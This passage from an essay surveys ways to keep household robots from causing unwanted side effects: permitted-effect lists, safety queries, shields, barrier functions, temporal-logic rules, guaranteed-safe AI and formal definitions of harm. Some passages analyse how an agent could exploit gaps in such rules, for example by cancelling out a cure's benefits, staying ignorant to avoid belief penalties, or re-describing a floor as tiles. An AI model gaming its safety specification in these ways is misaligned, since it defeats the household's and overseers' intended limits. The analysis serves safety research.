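Turner acknowledged that this approach guarantees that the AI obeys the list, but objected that somebody must first write down every feature, and that marking each one good or bad would add little to that work. A fair reply is that different people do the two jobs. An engineer can define "the rug is clean" once for a million homes, but only the family can say whether that matters to them. Turner's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that it is unclear how a real robot would decide whether a door that is ajar, or closed but unlocked,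 counts as "open".

### Finding a safe plan or proving that there is none

The 2018 method starts from a safe plan and improves it. Often the robot has no such plan, because every way of doing the job changes something it has no permission to change. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses this case. The robot starts with a probability that each feature is free to change. It then asks about one feature at a time, trying to ask as few questions as possible on average, and stops when it has found a safe plan or proved that none exists.

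In household terms, their worked example has two possible plans. Both dirty the rug, and one also moves a chair while the other moves a pram. The rug is free with probability 0.5, and the chair and the pram with probability 0.6 each. The robot needs fewer questions on average if it asks about the rug first, even though the rug is less likely to be free. This takes 1.7 questions on average, because half the time the answer is no and the robot can stop. If it starts with the chair and the answer is yes, it only has to ask about the rug. If the answer is no, it asks about the pram, and then about the rug if the pram is free. That takes 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2.6 = 2.24 questions on average.

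The general method works through two lists, the plans and the sets of features that could block them. No safe plan exists if every plan contains at least one locked feature. For the second list, Zhang and colleagues find the smallest sets of features that would block every plan if they were all locked, which here are the rug alone, and the chair and pram together. A safe plan exists if each blocking set contains a free feature. The simpler of their two rules picks the question with the most expected progress on both lists. The rug appears in one of the two blocking sets and in both plans, so it scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The chair scores 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5.

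A second rule also estimates how likely it is that any safe plan exists. If the rug is free with probability 0.9 but the chair and pram with only 0.1 each, the robot will probably have to give up, and the quickest way to find out is to ask about the chair and the pram. The simpler rule starts with the rug and needs 2.71 questions on average, while the second rule needs 2.09. In simulated rooms with up to 14 carpets, Zhang and colleagues found that both rules came close to the fewest possible questions, the second more so. Computing the best question to ask took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets.

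A proof that no safe plan exists is useful because the robot can then stop and report what is blocking it. But the proof depends on the accuracy of the list of features and of the robot's model of what it can do. Zhang and colleagues also assume that nothing changes unless the robot changes it, which excludes homes with pets or children. They further assume that permission for one feature gives no information about another, although permission to move one dining chair is usually evidence about whether the robot may move the others.

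Researchers have recently focused more on how people answer. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) have the robot learn a penalty for side effects by choosing both the situation to ask about and the form of the question. In a later version, Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2025) also consider how much effort each form of feedback takes and how likely the person is to give it. In simulation, their robot learned to avoid unwanted behaviour from relatively little feedback, and they tried the method with people and a physical robot.

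*LUDIUS* (2026), a test of everyday interactions between people and robots, includes a simpler rule. A robot given an ambiguous instruction must not guess if a mistake would be hard to undo, so it must ask before it throws something away, changes a device's settings or touches anything private. If told to take care of the dining table, it might ask whether to clear only the dishes, move the documents too, or wipe the table. These three fixed categories are much cruder than minimax regret, but a robot can apply them in a house that nobody has divided into features.

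### Robots that declare their effects

Engineers now build declared effects into robot software, mainly to check whether a skill has worked. *RegenHarness* (2026), a framework that connects an AI agent to robot skills, defines an effect as a change that the system can predict, observe and test. It may be a plain fact (the robot holds the cup), a relation (the cup is inside the drawer), a measured position, or a condition that must stay true for some time. Each subgoal has conditions that must hold before the robot starts and others that the system checks afterwards.

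These records are almost what a list of permitted effects would need, but *RegenHarness* limits effects to task-relevant changes, which leaves out side effects. For example, the system can confirm that the cup is in the drawer but have no record that the robot broke a saucer on the way.

*RoboPRO* (2026) tests robots in clean and cluttered rooms. Besides counting finished tasks, it measures how much the state of every other object has changed and how hard the arm has pressed on its surroundings. Success rates can fall substantially when these constraints are included. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the target object is free and everything else is locked. That is reasonable for picking up a cup, but too strict for clearing a table, where many objects have to move. Researchers also calculate the score after the robot has acted, so it doesn't help the robot predict what it will knock over.

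*ADF-EA* (2026) compares several systems that control a robot's actions step by step. Physical Agentic AI has skills with declared preconditions and expected effects, authorises each step separately and halts the mission if a step fails. According to its documentation, ROSClaw does not retry automatically when an interruption leaves the outcome unknown, and an operator reviews the case. This is sensible in a kitchen, because a robot that loses its camera while pouring can't tell whether the mug is full, and pouring again may make it overflow.

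Permitted effects are easier to enforce for software agents than for robots. *Agenra* (2026) is a language in which an application declares the effects its AI agent may have, such as sending one message to an address it has looked up. Each effect needs permission from both the user and the application, and a small program written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, checks every call before the tool runs. The check can be exact because the agent can send a message only by calling the tool that sends it. A robot, however, can wet a socket without issuing a command to do so.

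### Changes that the description misses

Turner published a list of cases that whitelisting gets wrong, and most of them apply to other effect lists too. If a robot erases a hard drive by passing a strong magnet over it, it incurs no penalty because the object is still a hard drive. Whitelisting also misses many changes in a kitchen, such as a salad touching raw chicken or two pill bottles having their lids swapped. Zhang and colleagues' robot would preserve the data if someone had thought to include "the data is intact" among its features. Turner later gave up the idea that impact is mainly a matter of objects changing identity. One counterexample was being locked in a room, which doesn't turn the person or the room into anything else.

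Slow changes go unpenalized for a different reason. Cameras are unreliable, so Turner's agent reduces the penalty for any shift in belief that could be noise. A shift of 0.85 in one step is clearly not noise, but the same shift spread over 85 steps is only 0.01 per step and could be. Turner replies that a more capable agent would have accurate beliefs and need no allowance for noise. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each feature with its value at the start of the task. But if the robot wipes a wooden table with too wet a cloth every evening, each evening is a new task with a new starting point, so the table warps without any one task changing it noticeably.

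Abram Demski, a researcher who works on the theory of AI agents, pointed out that penalizing changes in an agent's beliefs also rewards it for learning as little as possible. If a robot switches on the light and discovers that the vase is already broken, its beliefs shift just as they would if it had broken the vase itself. Turner had also noticed this problem and described a related one. An agent with a poor grasp of unseen objects could start something harmful, look away until it was over, and then mistake the wreckage for a new object.

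The hardest of these cases is a change in the agent's ontology, the set of things into which it divides the world. Suppose the list does not allow a floor to turn into loose tiles, so the agent leaves the floor alone. Later it learns more about buildings and comes to represent the floor as many tiles lying side by side. It can now take them up one by one without violating the list, which has not changed, because each tile remains a tile. Turner was at first optimistic, because a correct translation from the old description to the new one should give the same world the same score. But even given the correct translation, proving that a list keeps its meaning looked difficult.

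This was a thought experiment about advanced AI in 2018, but robots now revise their own descriptions in ordinary use. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a system in which a language model edits a robot's features as a person corrects it, and gives features with the same relevance to the task a single, more general name. This is a good way to learn from few corrections, but attaching permissions to those names without further checks would be risky. If the family lets the robot get the tea towel wet, and "tea towel" later becomes "fabric", the permission will also cover a silk scarf.

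One precaution is to let permissions lapse when the agent changes. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) addresses whether an old permission still holds after an agent has loaded a new skill, gained a tool, created a subordinate agent or moved to a new phase of its task. It doesn't require asking the user again after every update, which users would find unbearable, so there has to be a way to identify the changes that should end a permission. For a robot, replacing "floor" with "tiles" ought to be one of them, although the robot may treat it as routine learning.

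### Consequences of doing the task well

Even if the robot describes every object correctly, Krakovna's objection in the discussion of Turner's post still applies. Turner had written that whitelisting prevents an AI from curing people of cancer and then killing an equal number to keep its overall impact low. Krakovna replied that this is true only if the list includes all the important long-term consequences of achieving the goal, such as people living longer, and that capturing them all seems hard. If longer lives are missing from the list, the AI incurs a penalty for them and gains by cancelling them out.

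The kitchen robot faces a mild form of this problem whenever it cooks. Turning raw food into dinner is on its list of permitted effects. But guests stay later after a good dinner, and they use more plates, spill wine on the sofa and sometimes break a glass. Penalizing the robot for all of these effects gives it a reason to cook badly.

Turner answered that the objection arises only if the agent is penalized for what other people do. Krakovna had suggested counting only the changes that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing, which raises the separate question of what to compare the agent's effects with. Turner doubted that this was enough, because the guests who stay late are reacting to the dinner. Ignoring later effects would not work either, since, as Demski noted, an agent penalized only for immediate effects would face no penalty if every vase fell over just after it finished.

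Another reply tries to permit the consequences without listing them. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Worrying about the Vase*, Taylor and colleagues consider an AI that builds a house. They define follow-on effects as those "causally downstream from the achievement of the goal", such as the owner having somewhere to live. These are probably intended, while other effects, such as wrecking the neighbours' house for bricks, are probably not. A rule could therefore permit whatever follows from the finished house and few other effects. Taylor and colleagues add that the match between follow-on and intended effects is imperfect. If the robot serves a nut roast to a guest with a nut allergy, the allergic reaction is causally downstream of a successful dinner, just as the guest's enjoyment would have been, so the rule would permit it.

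Distinguishing the enjoyment from the allergic reaction requires judging which consequences are good. One commenter argued that an AI able to make such judgements reliably would not need a separate method for avoiding side effects. Turner replied that the list is extra protection, like an off switch, in case the AI's values turn out to be wrong. That seems right for the broken glass, which the list covers whatever the robot values, but the list doesn't protect the guest with the allergy.

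## Permitting whatever keeps the world in a safe set of states

A family could choose a safe set of states instead of listing the movements or changes it will permit. The set might include every state of the kitchen in which nothing is burning, nobody is hurt and the power strip is dry, and the robot could do anything that keeps the kitchen in that set.

Control engineers have a well-developed theory of this. Let S be the safe set, and let f(s, a, w) be the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s. The disturbance w is anything the robot doesn't control, such as a slippery floor or a person walking in. A set K of states inside S is control-invariant if:

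for every s in K, there is an action a such that f(s, a, w) is in K for every possible w.

In state s, the robot may take only the actions that satisfy this condition. A robot that starts in K and obeys the rule can never leave S, because each permitted action leads to another state with at least one permitted action.

K is usually smaller than S. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a car heading for a cliff. When a fast car is one metre from the edge, its state is in S because it is still on the road, but not in K because no action can keep the car on the road. The car must therefore plan more than one step ahead and avoid every state from which it can't stay in S, which means braking long before the edge.

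### Braking for a table leg and for a child

Suppose the kitchen robot is moving at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². It travels 0.2 m before the brakes act and another 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m while braking, so it needs 0.45 m to stop. If a table leg is 0.3 m ahead, a check that looks 0.1 seconds into the future would let the robot carry on, because it would still be 0.2 m from the leg. But the robot is already too close to stop, and will hit the leg at about 0.77 m/s even if it starts to brake at once.

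At speed v and clearance d, the robot is in K only if 0.2v + v²/4 ≤ d. Its top permitted speed is therefore 1.64 m/s with 1 m of clearance, 1 m/s with 0.45 m, and 0.35 m/s with 0.1 m. A single formula covers all these cases, whereas an allowlist with the entry "drive forward" would need a separate condition for each.

Now suppose the robot is driving along an empty corridor at 1 m/s when a three-year-old opens a door and steps out 0.3 m in front of it. The robot hits the child at 0.77 m/s. The proof is still correct, but a guarantee of this kind covers only the variables in the model. It shows that the robot will not hit anything whose distance appears in d, and d covered only the objects that the sensors had detected.

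Designers can add the hidden child to the model, but the robot must then move more cautiously. In *OcclusionCBF*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) treat each region the robot can't see as if someone might be in it. They expand the region at an assumed top speed and let the robot proceed only while it has a backup manoeuvre that stays clear of the expanding region. They prove that the robot then avoids any hidden obstacle whose movement the prediction covers. In their tests, the robot slowed down before the obstacle came into view. *OA-MPC* (2022) uses a similar worst case, in which a hidden pedestrian may move at top speed in any direction.

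If a door is 1 m ahead and a child behind it could run straight at the robot at 1.5 m/s, the robot must slow to about 0.63 m/s to be sure of stopping before they meet. If the child could run at 3 m/s, the limit falls to 0.23 m/s. A house has many doors, so a robot that allows for fast children at all of them will move very slowly. The guarantee still fails if a child on a scooter exceeds the assumed speed.

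Other omissions are harder to repair because they concern how objects are connected. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm passes every collision check because it never comes near the pitcher, but the cord drags the pitcher off the table. The paper also discusses 30 trials of a four-legged robot that worked out for itself which areas to keep out of. The remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or drawing a boundary in the wrong place, not from crossing a correct one. This suggests that these systems now enforce boundaries more reliably than they work out where the boundaries belong.

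### Shields and barrier functions

Alshiekh and colleagues enforce a safe set with a "shield", a program that removes unsafe actions from an agent's options or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. To build the shield, they model safety as a game in which the environment determines what happens next and the agent picks a response. An algorithm finds every state from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only actions that lead to those states. The agent can be a learning system that nobody understands, because the proof of safety depends only on the shield.

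Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and once opened, it must stay open for three seconds. If nobody draws water during that time, the level could rise by 6 litres. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though 94 litres is itself a safe level. The algorithm derived this limit itself from the tank's capacity, the flow rate and the three-second delay.

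The shield needs only a rough model of the environment, but the model has to include everything the environment might do. In the game, any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. If a pipe bursts and water comes in at 5 litres a second, the guarantee no longer applies.

Shields suit problems with a limited number of distinct states and actions. For smooth motion, engineers more often use control barrier functions, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey. A function h is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The robot may use any command that satisfies

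dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In other words, the robot may approach the edge, but it must approach more slowly the closer it gets. If h is the distance from the gripper to a hot pan and α(h) is simply h per second, the gripper may approach at up to 0.5 m/s from half a metre away and at up to 0.1 m/s from 10 cm. A filter then chooses the permitted command closest to the one that the robot's planner wanted. If sensor noise pushes the robot over the edge, the same condition steers it back.

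A robot with limited brakes or motors may be unable to carry out the command that the condition requires. Ames and colleagues solve this by choosing an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and defining h as the smallest margin the robot would have if it began that manoeuvre now.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flight tests of a related method on a modified F-16 fighter. The software blends the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre, giving the manoeuvre more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within its limits on g-force, altitude and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

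An F-16, however, has two advantages over a kitchen robot. Its instruments measure the quantities that the limits refer to, and it can nearly always return to level flight. A robot holding a pan of boiling soup can put it down safely only if there is a clear surface within reach, and someone may put shopping there before the robot does. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists what a safety filter needs: up-to-date estimates of the state with justified error bounds, corrections that the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the calculation fails.

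Researchers are now adding barrier functions to the AI models that turn images and instructions into robot movements (*Your Model Already Knows*, 2026). The filter in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) also accounts for what the robot is carrying. It lets an arm move a dry sponge freely over electronics, but restricts the arm much more when it holds a cup of water. The researchers tried it on five carrying tasks in a real kitchen. The filter would probably have stopped the robot from tipping the pan over the power strip, if the robot had recognised the strip.

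The guarantees for robot arms depend on narrow assumptions. *X-Safe* (2026) offers probabilistic protection against collisions, but only where the surroundings hardly move. Within that limit, the protection held on real hardware even when the arm received hostile commands. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) assumes obstacles of known shape and position, and a cat on the counter would violate both papers' assumptions.

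### Rules about order and timing

Some rules concern a sequence of events, such as releasing the pressure in a pressure cooker before taking off the lid. Once the lid is off, the cooker looks the same whether or not the robot released the pressure first. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic. G means "always", F "eventually", X "at the next step" and U "until". For example, G ¬(microwave on ∧ metal inside) forbids ever running the microwave with metal in it.

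*SAFEMIND* (2025) sorts the rules for household robots into three types. A factual constraint φ must hold in every state. A causal constraint p ≺ q requires action p to come before action q, such as releasing the pressure before opening the lid. A temporal constraint a : [t₁, t₂] requires action a to happen within a time window, such as pouring the oil no more than two steps after switching on the stove.

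The researchers built 5,558 test cases, each with an instruction and a picture. In some, the instruction itself is dangerous. In others, the scene makes a harmless instruction dangerous, such as "turn on the microwave" when a cat is inside. The rest test whether the agent puts steps in a safe order or obeys a constraint in the instruction. GPT-4o alone avoided violations 37.2% of the time, and the best existing agent design built on it did so 47.4% of the time. The researchers' own design, which looks up relevant safety rules and checks the task, the plan and the actions in turn, avoided violations 71.9% of the time and still completed about 94% of tasks. Every design had the most trouble with rules about timing.

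These figures come from models that are now old, and the improvement may partly reflect how closely the test tasks resembled those used to derive the agent's safety rules. The researchers drew the rules from 300 of the benchmark's tasks and tested the agent on the others, but the same process had generated all of them. The verdicts came from GPT-4 because the researchers thought ordinary language was too varied to check with fixed rules.

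*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead writes the rules in temporal logic and uses a program to run three tests. The program tests whether a model can translate a safety rule from English into logic, whether the model's plan obeys the rules, and whether the robot obeys them when it carries out the plan in simulation. For the last test, the program merges several runs of the same task into a branching tree and searches every branch for a violation.

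| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules translated correctly | 71.4% | 76.4% |
| Plans with no violation | 89.9% | 91.9% |
| Simulated runs with no violation | 67.3% | 55.0% |
| Simulated runs both safe and successful | 51.7% | 41.2% |

Both models did much worse when the robot had to act. Zhan and colleagues attribute this largely to details such as the exact coordinates of a movement, and to low-level controllers with no safety checks of their own. The comparison isn't exact, because the plans and the runs used different simulators and sets of tasks, but it gives a good reason not to approve a robot based on its plans.

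They also asked Claude Opus 4.7 to judge runs they already knew to be safe or unsafe. It passed 95% of the safe runs but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either by passing them or blaming the wrong step. This casts some doubt on the *SAFEMIND* scores, although *SAFEMIND* used a different judge and different material. The model that judged Alt's kitchen tests was far more reliable, but it judged written answers, where danger is easier to spot than in a long record of movements.

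Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects violations but does not prove their absence. They sample five runs of each task, so a robot that behaves unsafely in 10% of runs will behave safely in all five 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Their rules also leave out clock time, which household simulators don't model accurately enough. A robot that leaves a stove on for a week therefore hasn't yet broken the rule that a lit stove must eventually be turned off. *SAFEMIND* sets deadlines in steps, but two steps could take four seconds or ten minutes.

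A robot also needs a reliable memory to follow a rule that depends on past events. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. Later, someone asks the robot to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and the task record may list it as cleaned. They argue that the restriction on using the cloth should stay in force until the robot has evidence about the cloth itself, such as a fresh inspection. This is sensible, but restrictions will accumulate in a busy house if the robot doesn't have time to clear them.

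### Who decides which states are safe

None of this mathematics determines which states belong in S. In the tests above, the researchers chose the rules, sometimes starting from a language model's draft. That is fine for a benchmark, but a family can reasonably disagree with a manufacturer, and family members can disagree with one another. A paring knife on the counter is acceptable to two adults who live alone but not to the parents of a toddler. A grandfather may want to leave a stockpot simmering overnight while his daughter wants every burner off by ten.

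The law and the manufacturer could set outer limits, which the household could then tighten. If its members disagree, the robot could be limited to states that all of them accept, which gives each person a veto, or allowed any state that at least one of them accepts, which lets a lodger permit states that a toddler's parents consider unsafe. Engineers can use control theory to calculate the consequences of either rule, but it gives them no reason to prefer one.

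The disturbance w also includes people's behaviour. If S excludes every state in which someone has a burn, then K must exclude every state from which the grandfather could burn himself whatever the robot does. That rules out nearly every state in which he can reach a working stove. Either K is empty, so the robot has no permitted actions, or the robot stays in K by locking him out of the kitchen. The designer could assume that he will always be careful, but then the guarantee holds only if he is. Or the designer could count only the burns that the robot causes, which would require a definition of causing harm.

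The rule also doesn't help when the world is already outside S. If a pan is on fire when the robot comes in, no action will put the next state in S, and the robot needs some other way to choose between fetching a lid and fetching water. A barrier function can steer a robot back towards S when its distance from S can be measured, but a kitchen fire has no single measure of that distance.

### Guaranteed safe AI

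In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this approach from particular machines to AI systems in general. In their proposal, a world model predicts how the AI's outputs will affect the world, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. They add that collective deliberation should ideally determine the acceptable level of risk.

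"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models, safety specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide. The scale for world models starts with having no model, includes a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and ends with models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The weakest specifications rely on the intuitions of human judges, and the strongest would encode everything people might want in every context. Verifiers range from informal testing to a proof short enough for a person to read.

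The proposal is most convincing for narrow jobs, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues also give the example of a household robot whose specification is to carry out diverse tasks and navigate safely around people, "ensuring no harm comes to humans". That specification restates the family's wish without making it more exact. The robot's world model covers the layouts of homes and the constraints on the robot, and the lamp cord does not obviously fall under either.

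In 2024, writing proofs took so much specialised labour that it looked like a serious obstacle, and Dalrymple and colleagues hoped AI would take over much of the work. AI systems now write long machine-checked proofs, so the main difficulty is in the other two parts.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification for physical systems, objects that a proof concerns a mathematical model, not the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this point. They note that even with a perfect theory of physics, nobody could tell whether a molecule is toxic without measurements of human cells. Finding out whether the glass on the table is cracked also takes measurement.

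Proponents of this approach have three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But this guarantee can become very weak over many steps. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. If ε is one in a million, the bound after 1,000 steps is 99.9%, but if ε is one in a thousand, it is only 37%. There is also no obvious way to measure ε in a house that the robot has never entered.

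The second reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right and is a good reason to build world models, but it doesn't show that the resulting assurance will be strong enough to call "guaranteed".

Finally, they argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But a verifier's task is harder than a dangerous AI's, because the AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while the verifier has to rule out unacceptable results from everything the AI might do.

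### Respecting boundaries

Even with a perfect world model, someone would still have to specify which states are safe. The AI researcher Andrew Critch and others have developed a proposal to define safety as respect for the boundaries of people and other living things. In this proposal, a person has an inside, an outside and a boundary between them, such as the skin and the senses. An AI may affect the inside only through channels that the person controls, so it may offer her soup but not pour it down her throat.

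This rule is attractive because the AI would not need to know what people value. It could leave them to pursue their own ends, which is close to the intended meaning of "human-compatible". The rule also clearly forbids colliding with the child in the corridor, since a collision is an uninvited push on someone's body.

If the boundary is the grandfather's skin, the robot may lock him in or out of the kitchen, because it never touches him. Extending the boundary to cover freedom of movement would protect him, but it could also forbid the robot from standing in a doorway, since that limits his movement too.

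Consent is also difficult to represent in the state. A care robot may make the same movements when washing a patient who has agreed to it as when grabbing a stranger, so the state has to record who has consented to what, which no camera can measure directly. The record must change as soon as the patient says stop, and the specification needs a rule for people who can't give valid consent, such as a toddler who refuses to have a splinter taken out.

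Surgery is a harder case because cutting someone open clearly crosses a boundary, yet with consent it is often the best thing anyone can do for them. A strict consent rule would let an unconscious patient with internal bleeding die, while an exception for what the patient would have wanted requires the AI to judge the patient's values after all. Consent to an operation also covers only some of what a surgeon could do, so the specification has to define which effects are acceptable within the boundary as well as when crossing it is permitted.

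A robot that strictly followed the rule could never cross a boundary without consent, so it could neither cook nor clean. When it fries onions, particles from the pan enter the lungs of everyone in the flat, and perhaps of the neighbours, none of whom agreed to it. Wiping the counter afterwards kills millions of bacteria, which are living things with their own boundaries. The robot's designers would have to exempt bacteria and accept some smoke, and to decide how much, they would have to consider what the smoke does to the people who breathe it.

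## Rules that forbid harm

Smoke from a frying pan matters because it may harm the people who breathe it. A harm-based rule is therefore more direct, because it forbids any harm above a stated limit, whatever causes it.

### Rules and standards

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that every general word has a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, which logic alone cannot decide. Lon Fuller replied in the same year that a rule's purpose matters even in clear cases. If people want to put a wartime truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, the truck is certainly a vehicle, but whoever wrote the rule probably did not mean to keep it out.

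The park could instead forbid anything that endangers or disturbs visitors. Lawyers call this a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when somebody works out what the law forbids. A ban on driving above 55 miles per hour settles in advance which speeds are too fast, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed leaves a court to decide afterwards. A rule takes more work to write because somebody has to study the cases first, but it then takes less work to apply than a standard, which requires somebody to study each case as it comes up. If a good rule about pans on stoves takes 1,000 hours to write, and judging one pan under a standard takes an hour, the rule saves time only if there are more than 1,000 pans to judge.

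A harm-based rule is a standard in this sense. Kaplow's argument favours standards where cases are rare or very different from one another, as most hazards in an open environment are. "Cause no harm" covers steel wrenches beside an MRI scanner even if nobody has thought of that hazard. AI also strengthens the case for standards, since a model that can judge a pan in a second removes most of the extra work of applying one.

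How well a standard works depends on who applies it. Two sensible people may disagree about whether it is harmful to leave a pan handle sticking out when the only child in the house is asleep. A family that tells its robot only to cause no harm leaves nearly every decision to whoever judges what counts as harm.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Most definitions of harm compare what happened to someone with what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual Harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) formalizes this comparison and illustrates it with two treatments for a disease that half of all patients survive untreated. Treatment A cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment B cures 80% but kills the other 20% through an unpredictable allergic reaction.

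Out of 100 patients, treatment A cures 60, and half of the other 40 recover by themselves, so 80 survive. Treatment B also leaves 80 alive, but it kills the other 20, 10 of whom would have recovered without treatment. A leaves nobody worse off. Most doctors would choose A, even though the survival rates are the same.

Let a be the action, y the outcome, and U(y) how good that outcome is for the person. The harm is

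harm(a, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, y) · max[0, U(y′) − U(y)],

where the sum runs over every outcome y′ that a default action, here giving no treatment, might have led to. P(y′ | a, y) is the probability that it would have led to y′, given what actually happened. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, each patient whom B kills has suffered an expected harm of 0.5, and the average over all patients is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. For A it is zero. The maximum prevents a benefit to one patient from cancelling the harm to another.

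Richens and colleagues then have the agent maximise utility minus λ times harm, and any λ above zero makes it choose A. They also prove that a learning system that cannot reason about what would have happened otherwise is bound to act harmfully after some changes in its environment. This is a strong argument for including harm in the agent's objective, but calculating harm requires a causal model. A trial that only counted survivors would find no difference between A and B. To tell them apart, a doctor has to know how each one kills or cures, and a robot would need similar knowledge about everything in the kitchen.

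The example is also a reason not to set the limit at zero. If B were the only treatment, a rule against causing any harm would forbid it, and 50 patients would survive instead of 80.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose the robot knocks a pan of boiling water over the grandfather's hand. A moment later his granddaughter pulls the tablecloth, which would have tipped the same pan onto his hand. He would have been just as badly off without the robot's mistake, so the harm is zero under the basic counterfactual definition. A rule based on this definition would also allow the robot to break a plate that a toddler was about to break.

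Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) deal with such cases in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. In their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- the outcome is worse for that person than a default level of wellbeing;
- for some alternative action, the agent's doing what it did instead of the alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one.

Their test of causation allows some of the actual facts to be held fixed while the action varies. One such fact here is that the granddaughter's tug spilled no water, because the pan was already empty. With that fact fixed, the grandfather's hand would not have been burned if the robot had not hit the pan. The robot therefore caused the burn, and a burnt hand is worse than any reasonable default outcome.

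The two accounts also differ on failure to help. If the grandfather chokes while the robot goes on loading the dishwasher, Richens and colleagues would count this as harm if the robot's default action is to call for help, but not if it is to carry on with the task. Beckers and colleagues instead set a default for the person. That default surely includes being able to breathe, and the robot could have called an ambulance, so by their account it harmed him.

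The philosopher Ben Bradley gives a contrasting example, in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them. Robin is worse off than if Batman had handed them over, but hardly anyone would say that Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues can agree, provided that Robin's default does not include new golf clubs. Whether an action counts as harm therefore depends heavily on the default. If a person's default includes enough to eat, the robot harms every hungry person in the neighbourhood whom it could have fed from the family's fridge but didn't.

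A ban on harm works even less well when two people are at risk. Suppose a toddler is reaching for a hot pan, and the robot can pull her away only by knocking her grandfather over. If the default action is to stand still, the counterfactual definition counts the grandfather's bruises as harm but not the toddler's burn, so the ban prevents the robot from rescuing her. On the causal account, standing still harms the toddler and pulling her away harms the grandfather, so a strict ban forbids both.

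The robot has to weigh one harm against the other. In *Quantifying Harm* (2023), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern show that the obvious method, adding up each person's expected harm, can give unacceptable answers. Suppose a serious burn counts as 500 and being woken by an alarm counts as 1. A robot that minimised the sum would let one person be seriously burned rather than wake 600 neighbours. They discuss alternatives from decision theory, but somebody has to choose among them, and a family might well choose differently from its neighbours.

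### Seven ways to start a forest fire

Both definitions depend on which later events count as the agent's doing. In the essay on whitelisting, Turner set out a series of ways in which someone might start a small forest fire in California:

- light it directly;
- do something that starts it some time later or some distance away;
- deliberately persuade another person to start it;
- incite someone by accident, though perhaps predictably;
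- set off a fairly complicated chain of events that convinces someone to start it;
- set off a butterfly effect that starts it;
- set off a butterfly effect that convinces someone to start it, whether or not they were already inclined to.

Turner saw no significant difference in responsibility between these seven cases, taken literally. In each case there is a fire if the person acts and no fire otherwise. Under the basic counterfactual definition, all seven are also equally harmful if the fires are equally bad. Turner suspected that we treat some effects as beyond our control only because we are unsure what our actions will lead to.

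The law limits which harms a person counts as having caused. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and Tony Honoré describe a man who drops a lit cigarette in some bracken. The flames are about to die out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. They hold that the stranger caused the forest fire and the smoker did not, because another person's free and deliberate act breaks the chain of causation, though an ordinary breeze would not.

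This line works less well for an AI that predicts people accurately. If the robot knows that a visitor plans to burn the house down and hands him the matches he asks for, his free choice should not excuse the robot. The law has separate rules for people who help someone commit a crime, and a harm-based rule for robots would need something similar.

Another approach counts an effect as the agent's doing if the agent can predict that its action makes the effect noticeably more likely than the default would. For example, dropping a match in dry grass might raise the chance of a fire from 0.01% to 90%. Waving the robot's arm could in principle set off a storm that ends in a lightning strike, but so could keeping the arm still, so the predicted difference is zero. This test excludes such butterfly effects without any theory of responsibility, and it still counts the effects of persuasion whenever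 the agent can tell that the persuasion is likely to work.

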